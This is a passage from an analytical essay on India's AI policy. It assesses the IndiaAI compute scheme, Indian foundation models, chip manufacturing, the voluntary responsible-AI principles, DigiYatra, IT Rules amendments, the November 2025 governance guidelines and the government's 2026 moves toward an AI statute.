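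The terms of access explain some of the weak demand. A consultant interviewed for Singh's *India's AI compute race* (2026) said that more than 60% of the start-ups asking for GPUs wanted them to run finished models for customers. Those companies need reliable service at predictable prices, but the scheme capped leases at seven days, and AIRAWAT had suffered downtime. The Ken's *India has two sovereign-AI programmes. One is official, the other isn't* reports that start-ups often choose Amazon, Microsoft or Google instead because their investors' funding comes with cloud credits. Panday and Samdub underestimated how many GPUs the state could assemble, but they were right that assembling them would not free Indian companies from foreign clouds.

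Their complaint about public cost looked exaggerated at first, because the mission spent so little. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) reports that it spent 19 crore rupees in 2024-25 and that the next year's budget was cut from 2,000 crore to 800 crore. By 9 February 2026 the implementing body had received 401 crore, less than 4% of the five-year total.

The complaint became much stronger in October 2026, when a senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now" and that the government would probably encourage suppliers to sell computing time to customers anywhere in the world at commercial rates. In its latest round, for 10,000 more GPUs, the government will buy five years of computing time from the winning bidders and distribute it as users apply. If too few apply, taxpayers will have paid for idle chips that private companies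 own, which is the transfer of risk Vipra had warned about.

### Indian models on foreign chips

The government had chosen twenty proposals for Indian foundation models by August 2026, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). Sarvam had released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Other companies had released speech and video models, and BharatGen, a project led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, had released multilingual ones. This is a clear advance on early 2024 and weakens Panday and Samdub's doubt that the policy would give AI development a meaningful boost, though it does not show that the models are good or widely used. The companies keep the intellectual property, which supports Panday and Samdub's point about private benefit.

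The data platform, AIKosh, has grown, but its use is modest. It held 7,541 datasets in February 2026 and had recorded 26,000 downloads by the previous December, according to another paper from the Press Information Bureau. That is three or four downloads per dataset. The objection about the services industry also stands, because the scheme does not list the large exporters among its users, although start-ups selling to businesses can apply.

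Chip manufacturing has done better than Panday and Samdub expected. They called the incentive scheme a "nonstarter" because nobody had yet built a fabrication plant. By August 2026 the government had approved twelve semiconductor projects, and three had begun commercial production. The cabinet approved a second programme in July, worth 1.27 trillion rupees (1.27 lakh crore), as reported in Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026).

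These projects have not yet reduced India's dependence on foreign chips, the dependence that matters most for AI. The mission's GPUs still come from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and other foreign companies, and in March 2025 the government thought an Indian GPU was three to five years away. The Tribune's *The GPU gap in AI dream* warns that export controls could restrict supply. Nvidia also has a stake in Sarvam, one of the leading model builders in India's sovereign AI effort. In *India's AI Diplomacy through the AI Impact Summit*, Nachiappan suggests that sovereign AI may in practice amount to interdependence. Although he had praised the ministry's agility over the advisory, he and Panday largely agree about imported chips.

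## Voluntary principles or binding law

While the government was subsidising AI companies, it promised that Indian AI would be "responsible". In their AI Now Institute chapter, Panday and Samdub call this regulatory grandstanding and argue that it did little about the harm AI does to people. Their first example is from April 2023, when Chandrasekhar said that India would not regulate AI, so as to encourage innovation. Two months later he called for regulation to protect users. This reversal proves little by itself, because a minister can reasonably change his mind a few months after the release of ChatGPT. Their evidence about what the government's principles achieved is stronger.

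### Principles without duties

NITI Aayog published its principles for responsible AI in 2021, in collaboration with the World Economic Forum. They cover safety, equality, non-discrimination, privacy, transparency, accountability and "positive human values". NITI Aayog proposed self-regulation for low-risk uses and wrote that the government "may mandate responsible AI practices" for high-risk ones, but it did not specify which uses belonged in each category. A company selling software to screen job applicants could decide for itself that its product was low-risk, and no one was responsible for reviewing that decision.

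In November 2022 NITI Aayog applied the principles to DigiYatra, the airport facial recognition system. The government went on promoting the system without the recommended legal safeguards. Panday and Samdub cite a January 2024 newspaper report that airport security staff were enrolling passengers without their consent.

A passenger enrolled in this way had few places to complain. NITI Aayog cannot regulate anyone. Parliament had passed a data protection law the previous August, but it does not take full effect until 13 May 2027, according to Nadkarni (2026) in the IAPP column *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. Even then, the law's broad exemptions may limit the passenger's protection. Citing a critique by the Internet Freedom Foundation, Panday and Samdub also object to the law's weak requirements to notify people and its vague permission to process data without consent. They quote a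 commentator who thought the law was really a data processing law.

DigiYatra is their most persuasive example because the safeguards were the idea of the government's own think tank.

### Who gets consulted

Panday and Samdub blame much of this on how India makes policy. From March 2023, MeitY consulted only selected groups on the Digital India Act, its planned replacement for the IT Act. It left out civil society, frontline workers, labour organisations and users, and did not publish a draft. A public presentation on the proposed law treated the harms of AI mainly as misinformation. Panday and Samdub conclude that without public consultation, the state and companies decide what "safe" and "responsible" mean, and harms involving workers' rights, exclusion and bias go unaddressed.

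This is plausible, because politicians notice deepfakes of themselves and companies notice rules that cost them money, while a labourer wrongly denied welfare because of a biometric error has no comparable access to the ministry. Panday and Samdub point to criticism that Aadhaar excluded some of India's most vulnerable people from public services in this way.

But consultation is not enough. The data protection law went through years of it and still did not address the main objections. Requiring the government to publish and answer the comments might have helped more than another round of meetings.

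MeitY can reply that it has become more open. In September 2025 Vaishnaw said that the government had held more than 3,000 consultations on its forthcoming AI guidelines, according to The Week's *India's AI safety push* (2025). The ministry had also published a draft report for comment that January, which it never did for the Digital India Act. But the figure of 3,000 does not show how many consultations were with workers or users, or whether any changed the guidelines.

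### The case for existing law

In its February 2025 comments on the January draft, the Internet Governance Project argued that "AI" is a marketing term for advanced machine learning, which has been used for thirty years in products such as spam filters and translation software. A general power to govern AI would therefore be a power to govern all digital technology, including the technology people use to express themselves.

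The group wanted to rely mainly on contracts and existing law. Publishers already license their text as training data, and a hospital buying a diagnostic tool can negotiate over who pays if it fails. Gender discrimination is already illegal in India, so a victim could challenge a discriminatory AI system. But the group thought a generic self-regulatory approach would fail, and suggested that diagnostic software might need the same review as prescription drugs, and navigation software the same review as other aviation technology.

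Contracts protect only the people who sign them. Neither the DigiYatra passenger nor a job applicant rejected by an employer's software has a contract with the software's developer. The discrimination argument has a similar weakness, because it assumes that someone can prove the discrimination. The applicant sees only the rejection, not the evidence in the employer's and developer's systems. A duty to test for bias and keep records would make the existing right easier to use, but it would be a new rule, and the group was reluctant to add many.

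Indian courts have since applied existing law to cases about deepfakes and AI training. In April 2026 the Bombay High Court moved to protect the actor Kartik Aaryan from deepfake videos and voice clones, and the Delhi High Court did the same for the actor Allu Arjun, as Nadkarni's April column reports. In July the Delhi High Court refused the news agency ANI interim relief against OpenAI. It found, at that preliminary stage, that India's fair-dealing exception covered storing ANI's articles for training.

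In Nadkarni's columns, most of the people who won court orders against deepfakes were film stars or politicians. An exception was a woman living in Singapore, for whom the Madras High Court ordered a police investigation into the circulation of morphed images. Existing law can deal with deepfakes, but it works best for people with good lawyers. In August the Bombay High Court asked why platforms had no effective process for removing plainly abusive material without a court case (Nadkarni's August column).

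### Whether the two positions fit together

Panday and Samdub agree with the Internet Governance Project more than the tone of their chapter and its comments suggests. Both are wary of executive discretion. Panday and Samdub think talk of responsibility helps the government control AI companies, while the Project asked for checks and balances on any new AI body. Both also think general principles achieve little. The Project's proposal to regulate products by their use and the damage they could do would fill the gap Panday and Samdub found in NITI Aayog's framework.

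Panday and Samdub differ from the Internet Governance Project on markets. The group wanted regulation to promote competition and innovation as well as safety, and expected private companies to take the lead in lower-risk sectors. Panday and Samdub thought companies already had too much influence over the agenda. Workers are central to their conclusion, but the group's comments do not mention them. The comments are unsigned, so this may reflect a difference between colleagues rather than a change in Panday's own view.

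Binding rules that are not specific to AI could reconcile the two positions. Aadhaar excluded people without using a modern AI model, and DigiYatra would be just as objectionable if its enrolment system were ordinary software. A data protection law with fewer exemptions for the state would help in both cases without requiring a definition of AI. The harms to workers that Panday and Samdub describe are harder to address this way, because a company that automates its back office may not break any contract or misuse any data.

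### The guidelines of November 2025

MeitY released the *India AI Governance Guidelines* on 5 November 2025. The drafting committee came close to the Internet Governance Project's position on the main question. It said that existing laws could address many of the risks, that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage", and that sectoral regulators should govern the uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. But the committee also set out seven broad principles, or "sutras", such as "People First" and "Innovation over Restraint", and favoured "techno-legal" measures, meaning technical tools such as watermarks that carry out a legal policy. The Project had criticised both approaches, and had warned that techno-legal tools might not deal with bias, misuse or gaps in accountability.

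The case for flexibility is that a law written early may regulate the wrong thing. The committee cited AI agents as one development that might require the government to rethink its approach. It also worried about burdening a young industry and acknowledged that regulators had limited capacity. Voluntary measures would let the government learn what worked and make some of them compulsory later. Vaishnaw has said that when innovation and regulation conflict, "we consciously tilt towards innovation", unlike Europe (Outlook Business' *India Bets on Innovation Over Regulation in AI*).

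The committee did find gaps in existing law. It recommended a review of the law against prenatal sex selection, because a model that reads medical scans could be misused to determine the sex of a foetus. It also thought the IT Act needed amending to clarify how the Act classifies AI developers and deployers. This supports Panday's observation in March 2024 that the IT Rules did not clearly cover AI models.

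The committee also thought that safe harbour would not protect many systems that generate or modify content. If so, MeitY has less leverage over a company that offers only a chatbot than its advisories implied, because the company has no protection to lose.

Sinha (2025), in *India’s New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing*, called the plan "conspicuously light" on accountability and liability. The committee blamed a lack of predictable and timely enforcement, but Sinha found no substantive proposal for improving it. The committee supported graded liability, which bases a company's responsibility on its function, the level of risk and the care it took. But it also warned that accountability could stifle innovation. Sinha noted that only deepfakes, a politically sensitive subject, got specific treatment, while face recognition in public services got "a wide berth".

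Sinha is a little harsh, since the proposed changes to the IT Act would address a real problem. The government has more or less conceded the point on enforcement. PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an official summary from February, acknowledges that voluntary frameworks "lack legal enforceability", that it is unclear how to divide liability between developers, deployers and users, and that users often have no effective way to complain. A company can promise to test its hiring software for bias and then quietly stop, and a rejected applicant cannot sue over the broken promise unless some other law applies.

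Sinha's remark about deepfakes also fits Panday and Samdub's argument about who sets the agenda. The government was willing to write specific rules about a harm that affected politicians, but it offered DigiYatra passengers only voluntary principles.

### New bodies and binding rules

The committee had proposed a central group to coordinate AI policy. On 13 April 2026, MeitY announced the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG), chaired by Vaishnaw. Its members include the government's chief economic adviser, the head of NITI Aayog, senior officials from several departments and a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat. MeitY's top civil servant chairs a Technology and Policy Expert Committee that advises the group.

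AIGEG coordinates ministries, assesses AI's effect on jobs, plans deployment over the next decade, and sorts uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". Parliament did not create it by statute, and the mandate Nadkarni describes does not let it fine companies or hear complaints. The bodies that can, including the central bank, the competition authority and the Data Protection Board, are not members.

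The mandate on jobs is the closest the government has come to answering Panday and Samdub's complaint about workers. But none of the members Nadkarni names represents workers. For the expert committee, Nadkarni names three industry associations and two academics, but no civil society group. Sorting uses into three categories could supply the risk classification that NITI Aayog never produced, but only if "defer" has legal consequences. So far, the sorting appears to be advice to the government about what to adopt.

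Sectoral regulation has moved faster. In June 2026 the Reserve Bank of India required banks to submit board-approved assessments of their exposure to cyber risks from the most advanced AI models. It also published draft guidance on how financial companies should manage the risks of the models they use, including those they buy from others. The Internet Governance Project recommended this kind of regulation, but it depends on a capable sector regulator like the Reserve Bank, and no such regulator oversees the use of hiring software.

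The clearest binding duties are in the amendments to the IT Rules that took effect on 20 February 2026. They require platforms to detect and label synthetically generated information and to restrict harmful AI content, and they came with the new three-hour deadline for removals. The deadline helps people shown in fake sexual videos, because a removal order that comes after a week may be useless. But it leaves platforms little time to check whether a notice is lawful, and they lose safe harbour if they wrongly keep a post, while they usually lose nothing for wrongly removing one.

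Later proposals would extend these duties. Labels on AI-made video, which must now be "prominently visible", would have to stay "continuous and clearly visible" throughout, and platforms would have to embed permanent identifiers. The draft MeitY published on 30 March 2026 (date from Khaitan & Co's *Global AI Brief*, 2026) would also require companies to follow the ministry's advisories on the IT Rules. The November guidelines would still not be binding, because they are not guidance on the IT Rules, but MeitY could repeat parts of them in an advisory if the IT Act supported it.

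The Editors Guild of India and DIGIPUB, an association of digital news publishers, demanded the "unconditional withdrawal" of the draft amendments. The Software Freedom Law Centre, a digital rights group, warned of unprecedented censorship. Rights groups' demand for weaker content rules is consistent with their demand for stronger data protection. They want duties that courts can enforce against the state as well as against companies, and a rule that gives force to a ministry's future advisories mainly adds to the state's power.

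In mid-2026 MeitY gave WhatsApp three days to explain why a new username feature, which the ministry feared would help fraudsters, should not lead to action under section 79. It also asked WhatsApp to delay the feature's Indian launch until the ministry had finished consulting. According to Nadkarni, the episode raised the question of whether safe harbour was turning into a requirement for approval before launch. MeitY had dropped that requirement for AI models in March 2024, but its notice to WhatsApp had nearly the same effect.

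### The move towards an AI statute

On 19 December 2025 the government told the upper house of Parliament that India did not yet need a single cross-sector AI law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). In February the official summary of the guidelines still listed new laws as a long-term step.

The position changed within months. In June 2026 Vaishnaw said there was "a requirement for a new law" because AI had changed so much since Parliament passed the IT Act in 2000, and that the ministry was discussing the matter with industry (exchange4media, *AI era may need a new rulebook, says Vaishnaw*). On 3 July S. Krishnan, MeitY's top civil servant, said that rules under existing laws had dealt with the initial concerns but that "we may need to make a new law" (Kumar 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*).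 Six days later he announced that the ministry would begin drafting and consult different groups.

This is a bigger reversal than Chandrasekhar's in 2023, but it is consistent with the guidelines, which had ruled out a law only for the time being. The government's main concern seems to have been security. Krishnan was speaking at a cybersecurity event, and the central bank was already dealing with the risks of "Mythos-class" models, a reference to Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Bias and exclusion were already known problems when the government decided against a law in 2025, so they are unlikely to have changed its mind.

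On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within thirty days. *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (Aryan, 2026) lists its topics as safety and security, a "human-first" approach, training for workers, inclusion and limits on harm. Vaishnaw again favoured a techno-legal approach and expected industry to play a large part in implementing it. The list does at least include inclusion and workers, though retraining people whose jobs AI has replaced is different from giving workers rights when an employer introduces AI.

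Two weeks later Vaishnaw said that the risks of AI had crossed a threshold that called for legislation, and promised the consultation paper in the "coming weeks" (Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026)). This time citizens as well as companies would be able to comment. That would partly address Panday and Samdub's objection about consultation, although industry had been discussing the law with the ministry since at least June.

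Unlike the guidelines, a statute could define high-risk uses, give people a right to complain and limit what ministries may demand through advisories. Vietnam's new AI law, for example, sets different duties according to risk and the stage of an AI system's life. But a statute could also give MeitY broad power to make rules and leave all of those decisions to the ministry. It would then bind companies without reducing the discretion that worried both Panday and the Internet Governance Project.

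The consultation paper was about a month overdue on 6 December 2026, when Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported the ministry's explanation. Recent advances may well have made parts of the text out of date. But they were also Vaishnaw's reason for wanting a law, and waiting for AI to stop changing so quickly could delay public consultation for a long time.
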